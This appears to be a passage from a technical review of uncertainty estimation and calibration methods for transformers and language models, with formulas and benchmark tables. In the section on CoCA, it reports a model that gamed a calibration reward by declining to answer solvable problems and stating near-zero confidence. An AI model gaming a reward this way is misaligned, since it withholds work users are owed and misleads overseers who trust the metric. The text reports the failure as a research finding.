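Gladstone and colleagues also used perplexity to test their models on text that differed from the pretraining data to varying degrees. Extra steps and candidates helped more as the difference grew. An energy-based model with slightly worse perplexity than an ordinary transformer on the pretraining data (33.4 against 31.4) did better on three of four other datasets, including math word problems (43.3 against 49.6). These are gains in prediction from extra computation. The researchers did not test whether the energy itself rises on unfamiliar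 text, or whether it rises enough to warn a user.

The architecture is also incompatible with existing pretrained models, so the researchers had to train small models from scratch. For the same reason, a developer can't get energies from a current language model by fine-tuning it.

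## Carrying uncertainty through the attention layers

An output layer can use only what earlier layers pass to it, and ordinary attention discards some information about how well tokens match. Several research groups have therefore redesigned attention to represent uncertainty within the network and pass it forward along with the content.

An attention layer computes three vectors from each token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns a token's scores into the weights for averaging the values. Because the weights add up to 1, they depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 5, 3, 3 and 3 give weights of 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and so do scores of −1, −3, −3 and −3, even though no key matches the query well in the second case.

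### Gaussian process attention

Gaussian process attention puts a Gaussian process, which SNGP uses as its output layer, in every attention layer. The keys act as the known inputs, the values as noisy measurements at those inputs, and the query as the point where the layer needs a prediction. Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, give these equations for each coordinate v of the values:

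mean = K_qk (K_kk + σ²I)⁻¹ v

variance = K_qq − K_qk (K_kk + σ²I)⁻¹ K_kq

K_qk contains the similarities between queries and keys, K_kk those among the keys, and K_qq those among the queries. σ² is the assumed noise in the values, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose there is only one key, the noise is 0.1, and similarity is exp(−distance²/2), as in SNGP:

| Distance from query to key | Softmax output | Gaussian process mean | Gaussian process variance |
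|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v | 0.91 v | 0.09 |
| 1 | v | 0.55 v | 0.67 |
| 3 | v | 0.01 v | 1.00 |

When a query matches the keys poorly, the Gaussian process returns a value near zero with a high variance, whereas softmax attention still returns the full value.

The layer carries the variance forward by drawing a random output from a normal distribution with this mean and variance and passing it to the next layer. The system runs the network several times and averages the class probabilities. The confidence is still the highest class probability, but it now reflects the randomness in every layer.

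The variance formula doesn't include the values, so two keys that match the query equally well but carry contradictory values still produce a low variance. The keys also come from the same input as the query, so the variance measures how unusual a token is within its own sentence or picture, whereas SNGP's variance depends on the training examples. In the simplest version, queries and keys share the same weights, so every token matches its own key perfectly, and the variance can't exceed σ²/(1 + σ²), or 0.09 in the example. When Mahfoozi and colleagues added noise to 12 of the 256 patches in a picture of a bird, the variance rose mainly around those patches. This doesn't show that the variance detects unfamiliar inputs, since the noisy patches also differed from the rest of the picture.

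### From cubic to linear cost

The later versions build on sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA), which Chen and Li introduced in 2023. SGPA computes the mean as K_qk v and learns part of the variance during training. It still has to invert a matrix with a row for every token, so doubling the length of the input multiplies the computation by eight. A second version reduces this to a factor of four by using a separate, smaller set of representative points for the variance.

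SGPA also restricts what attention can express. A Gaussian process needs a symmetric measure of similarity, in which token A is as similar to B as B is to A. Ordinary attention has separate weights for queries and keys, so "it" can attend strongly to "dog" while "dog" attends only weakly to "it". SGPA must use the same weights for both queries and keys.

Bui, Tran Huu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation*, removed this restriction with two correlated Gaussian processes, one for queries and one for keys. Both are transformations of a shared process, which the layer evaluates at a set of latent points o:

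mean = K_qo (K_oo + σ²I)⁻¹ K_ok (K_kk + σ²I)⁻¹ z

Read from right to left, the formula first uses the keys and their rescaled values z to predict the shared process at the latent points, then uses those predictions to determine the output at the queries. The similarity function remains symmetric, but queries and keys enter it through different weights. KEP-SVGP, a 2024 method, also allows asymmetric attention. It multiplies the similarity matrix by its transpose in both orders, which always gives symmetric matrices.

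Mahfoozi and colleagues reduced the computation further with random features similar to those in SNGP. They approximate each similarity by the product of two lists of 64 sines and cosines. An algebraic identity lets the layer invert a 64 × 64 matrix instead of one whose size grows with the input. For 4,096 tokens, the main term in the operation count falls from about 69 billion to 17 million.

| Version | Year | Cost for n tokens | Asymmetric attention |
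|---|---|---|---|
| SGPA | 2023 | n³, or n² with separate points for the variance | No |
| Correlated | 2025 | n³ | Yes |
| Sparse correlated, m representative points | 2025 | n²m + m³ | Yes |
| Random features, M per token | 2026 | nM² | Only in the correlated variant |

On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, a single layer of the sparse correlated version ran out of memory beyond 512 tokens, and a single layer of SGPA ran out beyond 1,024. The random-feature versions ran at every length tested, up to 4,096 tokens.

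### Calibration on clean and corrupted images

Bui and colleagues used small vision transformers, with five layers and a width of 128. They trained the models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to the test photographs. "Kernel attention" in the table replaces softmax with a similarity function but has no Gaussian process.

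| Attention | Accuracy, corrupted images | ECE, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel attention, symmetric | 59.9% | 0.292 |
| Kernel attention, asymmetric | 60.3% | 0.304 |
| SGPA | 59.7% | 0.487 |
| Correlated | 58.6% | 0.192 |
| Sparse correlated | 61.7% | 0.249 |

The correlated versions were better calibrated, but the table provides little evidence that symmetry was the problem, because the symmetric and asymmetric forms of kernel attention differ by less than the variation between training runs. The improvement may come partly from a term that Bui and colleagues added to the training loss to penalise uncertain attention outputs.

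Their other results are mixed. On CoLA, where models judge whether sentences are grammatical, the full correlated version had a lower ECE than SGPA on sentences from new sources (0.230 against 0.271), but the sparse version had a higher one (0.306). They also tested whether the models could tell CIFAR-10 photographs from images in other collections. With the best of four detection scores, the sparse correlated version had an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.778 for SGPA and 0.762 for asymmetric kernel attention.

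Mahfoozi and colleagues used networks of the same depth and width, with roughly half a million weights in the attention and feed-forward layers. They trained them from scratch on three image and three text datasets. Averaged over the six, ECE was 0.093 for an ordinary transformer and 0.073 for the random-feature version. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on labelled examples, gave 0.086. On CIFAR-10-C, they compared these models:

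| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, worst corruption | ECE, clean | ECE, mildest corruption | ECE, worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 71.5% | 50.3% | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.209 |
| SNGP | 72.7% | 50.8% | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.207 |
| SGPA | 66.5% | 44.1% | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.161 |
| Random features, correlated | 73.7% | 49.0% | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.197 |
| Random features | 75.9% | 51.4% | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.160 |

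The random-feature version had the best accuracy throughout and the lowest ECE on corrupted images. Under the worst corruption, its calibration error was about a quarter lower than the ordinary transformer's. If the remaining error is overconfidence, the model averaged about 67% confidence but got 51% right. The correlated variant, which allows asymmetric attention, did worse than the symmetric one on these images but slightly better on two of the text datasets. The corruption test left out temperature scaling, so it doesn't show whether that much simpler method would have improved calibration as much. The Gaussian process models also averaged ten random runs per image, while the ordinary transformer and SNGP used one.

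The two studies report very different results for SGPA, whose average ECE on CIFAR-10-C was 0.487 in the earlier study and about 0.11 in the later one. Even the ordinary transformer in the later study, at about 0.14, was better calibrated than the best model in the earlier one. Training and implementation details evidently matter at least as much as the type of attention, so these figures are useful only for comparing models within the same study. Neither study applied its method to a pretrained language model.

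### The Credal Transformer

Ji, Song and Huang (2025), in *Credal Transformer*, keep the attention scores but treat them as evidence. For each query, the layer forms a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of attention weights. With a score s for each of L keys, the steps are:

evidence = exp(s)

α = evidence + 1

weight of a key = α / sum of all α

uncertainty U = L / sum of all α

The added 1 makes the overall level of the scores matter. If no key has any evidence, every α is 1, the weights are equal and U is 1. As evidence accumulates, the weights approach those of softmax and U approaches 0. With four keys, the formulas give the following results:

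| Scores | Softmax weights | Credal weights | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, −3, −3 (weak evidence) | 0.71, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 5, 3, 3, 3 (strong evidence) | 0.71, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 (strong evidence for every key) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.01 |

The first two rows show that the design recovers what softmax discards. The last row shows a weakness, because four equally strong matches give the lowest U in the table, while Ji and colleagues expect conflicting evidence to produce high uncertainty, as weak evidence does. U also depends on input length. If one key has a score of 5 and the others have almost no evidence, U is 0.03 with four keys and 0.87 with a thousand. In the longer input, the matching key gets only 13% of the attention, because each irrelevant key contributes its added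 1 to the total. Training could compensate by producing larger scores, but the same U would still mean different things at different lengths.

In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained a small classifier on synthetic sequences that followed a noisy pattern, then measured the average uncertainty in its last layer. It was 0.04 for new sequences with the same pattern, 0.14 for random sequences, and 0.20 for random sequences from a different range. Uncertainty was higher for unfamiliar sequences, as it should be, but averages don't show how often the values for familiar and unfamiliar sequences overlap, and Ji and colleagues didn't compare the results with an ordinary classifier's confidence. The design added only 4.4% to the time for a prediction and 11.6% to the time for a training step.

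Ji and colleagues present the design as a remedy for false statements by language models, which they attribute partly to softmax attention. They report that it can greatly reduce confident errors on unanswerable questions, but they don't give error rates, the dataset, or the model's size, so the claim remains untested. There is also reason to doubt it, because attention measures how well tokens in the context match each other, while a factual error often comes from something the model failed to learn in training. The words in a question about an obscure village's population may match each other well even if the model never learned the answer. The objection to Dirichlet output layers applies here too, because ordinary training doesn't push U to reflect what the model doesn't know.

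### UAT-Lite: dropout that changes attention

UAT-Lite starts from an existing model and leaves its weights as they are. Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, rely on dropout, a training technique that sets a random share of the network's values to zero. Developers normally switch dropout off after training. If they leave it on, the same input gives a slightly different result on each pass, and averaging the passes gives a common estimate of uncertainty known as Monte Carlo dropout. UAT-Lite also feeds the variation back into attention:

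1. The model processes the input ten times with dropout switched on.
2. For each token, the system measures how much the initial vector has varied over the passes so far, and averages this spread over the vector's coordinates to get a token uncertainty u.
3. On the next pass, every attention layer multiplies its scores by exp(−λu), where λ sets the strength of the effect.
4. The system averages the logits from all the passes and computes the probabilities from them.

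With λ = 0.5 and u = 0.2, a score of 4 becomes 3.62. Hossain and colleagues describe this as giving unstable tokens less influence, but their default setting uses the uncertainty of the token that is doing the attending. All of that token's scores shrink by the same factor, so it spreads its attention more evenly, regardless of which other tokens are unstable. Using the uncertainty of the token that receives attention would come closer to the stated aim, but it sharply reduced accuracy on one of the three main tasks.

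It is also doubtful that u measures what the model has failed to learn. If dropout on the initial vector is the only source of variation, the expected spread of each coordinate depends only on the coordinate's absolute value and the dropout rate. At the rate of 0.1 used here, the spread is a third of that value. When Hossain and colleagues multiplied all the vectors by a constant, the ranking of tokens by uncertainty changed almost completely, with rank correlations of 0.10 to 0.23. However, on one task u had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the uncertainty of the final prediction, so it may contain some useful information.

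UAT-Lite was tested on BERT-base, a pretrained model with 110 million parameters. The tasks were judging whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

| Method | ECE, SQuAD 2.0 | ECE, MNLI | ECE, SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
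| UAT-Lite, 10 passes | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| UAT-Lite with temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

UAT-Lite reduced average ECE by 10%, but plain Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of passes reduced it by 17%. Changing the attention scores therefore made calibration slightly worse on these tasks than using dropout alone. Temperature scaling reduced ECE by about two thirds and required almost no extra computation.

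UAT-Lite did little better on unfamiliar data. The most favourable of four tests was HANS, whose sentence pairs share many words but often differ in meaning. ECE on HANS was 0.309 for ordinary BERT, 0.228 with temperature scaling and 0.191 with temperature scaling and UAT-Lite combined. On the other three tests, temperature scaling alone was slightly better than the combination. UAT-Lite also did not help when the least confident predictions were rejected, since its error rate, averaged over all levels of rejection, was no lower than ordinary BERT's on any of the four tests.

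UAT-Lite took 22.7 times as long as a single ordinary pass. Hossain and colleagues recommend it for offline work or for selected difficult inputs. They tested only text classifiers and left generative language models for future work.

### A diffusion-inspired redesign

The Gaussian process designs treat each attention layer separately. Between those layers are feed-forward layers, which transform each token on its own and have no variance. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, argue that this interrupts the flow of uncertainty. They regroup the network so that each block ends with attention, and treat the preceding feed-forward layer as part of the calculation of the attention layer's mean and variance. Every block then becomes a random step:

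next hidden states ~ Normal(mean of current hidden states, variance of current hidden states)

Here the block computes the mean and variance from its input. A chain of such steps resembles a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image through many small random changes and uses the same network for each one. Dao and colleagues therefore train a single small network to imitate all the blocks. Their loss combines the error on the task with the KL divergence between the original block's distribution and the small network's, averaged over the blocks. To make a prediction, the system applies the small network repeatedly in place of the original blocks.

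The method, DIRECTOR, produces a new model that gives different answers from the original. For images, the new model has 2.7 million parameters, compared with 6.24 million in the original seven-layer transformer. For text, it has 2.59 million, compared with 3.38 million in the original five-layer transformer. The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, IMDB film reviews and CoLA. In the table, DIRECTOR starts from models with KEP-SVGP attention.

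| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, IMDB | ECE, CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.125 | 0.307 | 0.070 | 0.264 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.092 | 0.171 | 0.029 | 0.232 |
| SGPA | 0.019 | 0.103 | 0.060 | 0.262 |
| DIRECTOR | 0.052 | 0.214 | 0.032 | 0.129 |

DIRECTOR was better calibrated than the ordinary transformer on all four datasets, but temperature scaling beat it on two of them and SGPA beat it on both image sets. Its advantage is that it didn't lose accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it got 84.7% right, compared with 83.8% for the ordinary transformer and 75.6% for SGPA, and it had the best Brier score on all four datasets. Some of that gain may come from training a smaller network on the task again rather than from carrying the variance through the network.

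The improvement was smaller on corrupted images. Converting an ordinary vision transformer lowered its ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 0.243 to 0.223, while accuracy fell from 69.7% to 68.9%. The converted model was no better at recognising photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar (AUROC 0.83, compared with 0.87 before), although the results varied widely between runs. Converting a model with KEP-SVGP attention in its last two layers raised this AUROC from 0.88 to 0.92.

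Dao and colleagues also applied the method to a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and to Qwen-2.5, a pretrained language model with 494 million. DIRECTOR is the only one of these designs with a reported trial on a generative language model, though that model is very small by 2026 standards.

### Changing attention or adding a head

The best argument for changing attention is that uncertainty can then influence the prediction itself. A Gaussian process layer passes on less content when no key matches, whereas a confidence head only estimates confidence from what the network has already computed. The redesigned layers learn from ordinary training data, without the correctness labels that a confidence head needs. In some tests the redesign also improved accuracy, as the random-feature version did on CIFAR-10.

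For an existing language model, adding a head is more practical than replacing the attention layers. The model's weights were trained to work with softmax, so replacing those layers means retraining most or all of the model, which also changes its answers. The Gaussian process designs and UAT-Lite also need several passes per input, while SAPLMA and UHead need only one. UHead already lets developers use attention weights without redesigning the layers.

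The experiments don't show which approach gives the better confidence output, because none of these five papers compares its design with a head trained on correctness labels. Their results also come almost entirely from classification, where each answer is one of a few fixed options. In free text, a variance in the attention layers doesn't combine the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. A team training a small classifier from scratch could reasonably try random-feature attention, with temperature scaling as the baseline. For a large pretrained language model, a head is the better first choice until someone shows that redesigned attention finds errors a head would miss.

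## Training the confidence output

Developers train most confidence outputs, whatever their design, on answers labeled for correctness. The results depend on where those answers come from, who grades them, whether the main model is still changing, and what the loss rewards.

### Answers, graders and timing

The answers used to train the confidence output should come from the model itself, sampled as they will be in deployment. A head trained on invented errors, as SAPLMA was, may work less well on the model's own mistakes.

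The right grader depends on the task. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used exact string matching for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They used a program to compare mathematical expressions and Llama 3.1 8B to judge answers to tests such as TriviaQA. The mathematics checker made enough mistakes to destabilise training, so they kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a program can grade almost perfectly.

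Labels go out of date when the model changes, so a developer can either freeze the model first or train answers and confidence together, grading new answers at every step. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for training them together in *Confidence Before Answering*, saying that predictors trained on frozen labels tend to learn superficial patterns, such as how difficult a problem looks, instead of the model's own uncertainty.

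### Losses that reward the true probability

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the confidence output returns c. The expected squared error splits in the same way as in Yang and colleagues' theorem:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the loss is lowest at c = p. The expected cross-entropy is

−p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c)

The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to c is −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is also zero at c = p. Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest at c = p for every p. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. The table shows the expected losses for p = 0.7.

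| Stated confidence | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Absolute error would push every confidence above one half up to 1.

Here p is the share of correct answers among answers that look alike to the confidence output. A head that reads only the question can at best report the model's average accuracy on questions with similar hidden states. The result also holds only for data like the training data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary token probabilities, explaining that cross-entropy training matches them to frequencies in the training data, which gives good calibration if those data represent the real task.

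Squared error and cross-entropy differ in how strongly they correct a confident mistake. If a sigmoid produces the confidence c, the gradient of the loss with respect to the sigmoid's input for a wrong answer is c under cross-entropy and 2c²(1 − c) under squared error. At c = 0.99 these are 0.99 and about 0.02, so squared error barely corrects the mistake. Neither loss is always better, though. Damani and colleagues trained one classifier with each loss and tested both on unfamiliar tasks. Cross-entropy gave the lower Brier score after training on HotpotQA (0.27 against 0.32), while squared error gave the lower score after training on mathematics (0.28 against 0.34).

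ECE is a poor training target because a constant confidence equal to the average accuracy can bring it to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that ECE is not a proper scoring rule and recommends losses derived from proper ones. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) proves a related result for a model that answers the same question with varying amounts of evidence. Suppose the model's chance of success is 0.2 with no documents, 0.5 with one and 0.8 with two. A confidence of 0.5 in all three cases is right on average but misses every change. Calibration constrains only the average error on each problem, while the paper's training loss also bounds the error in the changes.

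### Hints instead of correctness labels

A model can also learn to output its confidence without anyone grading its answers. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) compare their method to an exam in which students can ask for hints in exchange for a small penalty. Good students save the hints for questions they are unsure about, so the number of hints they use indicates their confidence.

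Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, adapted this to a transformer. A small network reads the decoder's hidden states and returns a confidence c for each word. During training, the system mixes the correct word into the prediction:

mixed prediction = c × model's prediction + (1 − c) × correct word

If the model gives the correct word a probability p, the mixture gives it 1 − c(1 − p). The loss for that word is

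loss = −log(1 − c(1 − p)) − λ log c

The second term is the price of the hint. Without it, the network could set c to 0 and receive every answer free. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best confidence:

c = min(1, λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p)))

With λ = 0.5 and p = 0.2, the best c is 0.42. The hint cuts the total loss from 1.61 to 0.84, including the penalty for using it. With p = 0.9, a hint would raise the total loss, so the best c is 1, as it is for every p above 2/3. The best c never falls below 1/3, even when p is 0. The output is therefore a rescaled forecast of p, and a user would have to calibrate it before reading it as a chance of being right.

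Hints also weaken the training of the translation model. At λ = 0.5 and p = 0.2, the gradient that raises p is an eighth of what it would be without the hint, so the model learns least from the words it finds hardest. For this reason, Lu and colleagues offered hints on only half of each batch. They also started the penalty for hints, λ, at 30, which makes hints almost worthless, and lowered it gradually. They read confidence from the lower three of the decoder's six layers. When they used the top layer for both translation and confidence, translation quality fell sharply when the search considered many candidate translations. On English to German, BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, dropped from 27.3 to 25.6, while the ordinary model's score rose slightly.

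Two graduate students marked the words in 250 Chinese-to-English translations as acceptable or wrong. The learned confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.726 for the highest softmax probability and 0.865 for Monte Carlo dropout, which needs many forward passes. It was somewhat better than sentence probability at distinguishing medical text from the news used in training (0.721 against 0.641), but slightly worse on Tanzil, the easiest dataset to distinguish (0.895 against 0.905). The method suits developers who are already training a translation model and have reference translations but no quality ratings. It is hard to apply to open-ended answers, where no single next word is correct.

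### Reinforcement learning with a scoring rule

Reinforcement learning samples answers from a model, gives each a reward, and makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For reasoning tasks, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that this reward "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty".

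Damani and colleagues had the model write a confidence c after its answer and subtracted the squared confidence error from the reward:

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The expected reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The best report is again c = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Other combinations can fail, as the table of expected rewards at c = p shows.

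| Chance of being right | Correctness minus squared error | Squared-error penalty alone | Correctness minus cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

With the penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores higher than an honest attempt that is 90% likely to be correct. Cross-entropy has a similar problem even with a reward for correctness, because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer that is certain to be wrong can score higher than one with a 60% chance of being correct. The squared-error version avoids this but adds little reward for improvement on very hard questions. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17.

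In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They had removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They compared their method, RLCR, with ordinary reinforcement learning followed by a separate confidence model. The last three columns show averages over six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

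| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, others | AUROC, others | ECE, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary training, 7B classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
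| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR was the best calibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, though the plain answer probability ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better. The probe read the last layer, which Azaria and Mitchell consider a poor place to look for correctness. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is still large, and Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

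RLCR's advantage was smaller when the training data were mathematics problems. In that case, the separate classifier ranked answers to familiar problems better than RLCR did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67) and had the same ECE of 0.10, but it requires running a second model of the same size.

The RLCR model also writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The reward improved calibration more than this analysis did. Without the analysis, the model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, while asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

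### Confidence before the answer

If a model states its confidence first, a system can route or stop a question before the model generates a long answer. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to do this with a method called CoCA. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, each starting with a confidence. The target for that confidence is the share of correct answers in the group, which changes as the model improves. The confidence reward applies only to the tokens that state the confidence, and the correctness reward applies only to the answer.

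Training accuracy first and confidence afterwards failed badly. In the second stage, the reward depended only on how closely confidence matched the success rate. A model can score almost perfectly on this by never answering and reporting a confidence near zero. When asked for x, given that the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) are parallel, the model asked for more context and stated a confidence of 0.003, although the answer is −2. Confidence rewards rose while responses became much shorter, so a developer watching only the calibration score would have thought training was going well.

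Li and colleagues trained on mathematics and also tested on programming and factual questions. The probe in this table is a small two-layer network that reads the hidden states of a model trained only for correctness.

| Model and method | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, code | AUROC, facts | ECE, mathematics | ECE, code | ECE, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, probe | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
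| 3B, CoCA | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 7B, probe | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 7B, CoCA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

CoCA ranked answers better than the probe did on both unfamiliar tasks at both model sizes. The 7B model solved 77% of the code tasks, but its probe had an ECE of 0.71 on them, so the probe must have given most correct programs very low scores. However, the 7B probe was clearly better than CoCA on mathematics, and CoCA lowered the 7B model's accuracy on mathematics and facts by about two percentage points.

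Li and colleagues also compared CoCA with RLCR. RLCR had a substantially higher AUROC on mathematics (0.85, compared with 0.73 for CoCA), while CoCA was ahead on code and facts. Li and colleagues describe the AUROCs as broadly comparable. CoCA's confidence was available after about 10 tokens, compared with 840 for RLCR on mathematics.

### CALIBER: two confidences with different targets

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models at Cohere to report confidence both before and after reasoning. The target for the first value is the success rate over a group of answers to the same question, and the target for the second is whether the particular answer given is right.

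The choice of training target matters more when the model reports its confidence after answering than when it does so before. Before the answer, the target can be either the model's success rate on the question or a 0-or-1 label for whether a single answer was correct. These labels average to the success rate, so the confidence that minimizes squared error is the same for both targets, though single labels are noisier. After the answer, the success rate is the wrong target because it trains the model to report the same confidence for right and wrong answers to a question.

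When both were trained at once, the first confidence collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. The algorithm compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same question, so a reward that barely varies within the group has little influence. Every response in the group has the same target for its first confidence, so if the stated values are also similar, the rewards are nearly equal. Finlay and colleagues fixed this by training the first confidence alone at the start, for 400 of the 500 training steps with a 7B model and 100 steps with a 30B model.

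Training used only mathematics problems. The table gives ECE on three unseen tests, GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The middle rows show simplified versions of earlier methods, trained in the same way. The CALIBER figures use the confidence given after the answer.

| Confidence training | GPQA, 7B | TriviaQA, 7B | SimpleQA, 7B | GPQA, 30B | TriviaQA, 30B | SimpleQA, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
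| None, correctness reward only | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| Before answer, success rate | 0.387 | 0.130 | 0.661 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| After answer, own correctness (RLCR) | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| After answer, success rate | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.464 | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.492 |
| After answer, average of both targets | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.540 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.374 |
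| CALIBER | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE in five of the six comparisons. Swapping its two targets made ECE worse in all six, which supports matching each target to what the model has already written. CALIBER mainly improved calibration, since another method ranked answers at least as well on every test. With the 7B model on GPQA, for instance, CALIBER's AUROC was 0.585, while training on the success rate after the answer gave 0.622.

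A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would get a lower (better) Brier score than CALIBER on SimpleQA at both sizes and on GPQA at 7B (0.236 against 0.246). CALIBER does better than the constant on TriviaQA at both sizes and on GPQA at 30B. On SimpleQA, the 7B model gets only 5% right and has an ECE of 0.296, so it is still heavily overconfident.

### When the model makes too few errors

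All methods that learn from correctness labels need wrong answers, and strong models give few on easy data. If a model gets 980 of 1,000 training questions right, the head has only 20 errors to learn from. Harder questions would help, but they are expensive. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) reports that the few hundred questions in GPQA cost around $120,000 to make.

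Hager and colleagues propose training the confidence head, a linear probe, on a deliberately weakened version of the model. One method of weakening applies dropout to the attention layers. Another, called unlearning, trains the model to do worse on easy questions it used to answer well. The probe learns to predict correctness from the weakened model's hidden states, and the developer then attaches it to the original model, whose answers don't change. Hager and colleagues need no hard questions to decide how much to weaken the model, because they choose the setting whose probe gives the most varied scores on easy ones.

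They trained on 1,000 easy questions that the models answered with over 90% accuracy, then tested on GPQA and the science parts of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Across three models, two tests and two probe positions, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 cases. These are the results for probes that read the hidden state after the answer:

| Model and test | Accuracy | Brier, ordinary probe | Brier, dropout | Brier, constant at model accuracy | AUROC, ordinary probe | AUROC, dropout |
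|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 24.7% | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.186 | 0.685 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 36.6% | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.232 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Phi-4, GPQA | 55.1% | 0.396 | 0.292 | 0.247 | 0.591 | 0.574 |
| Phi-4, MMLU-Pro | 68.0% | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.218 | 0.683 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 12B, GPQA | 32.3% | 0.598 | 0.531 | 0.219 | 0.486 | 0.529 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU-Pro | 52.6% | 0.387 | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.732 | 0.694 |

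Dropout mostly lowered scores that had been far too high. It made the ranking worse in five of these six cases, and in four the result was still worse than a constant. The comparison favours the constant, because a developer without hard questions can't know the model's accuracy on them. But a few dozen labelled hard questions would give a fair estimate, and collecting them may be a better use of effort than damaging the model with dropout.

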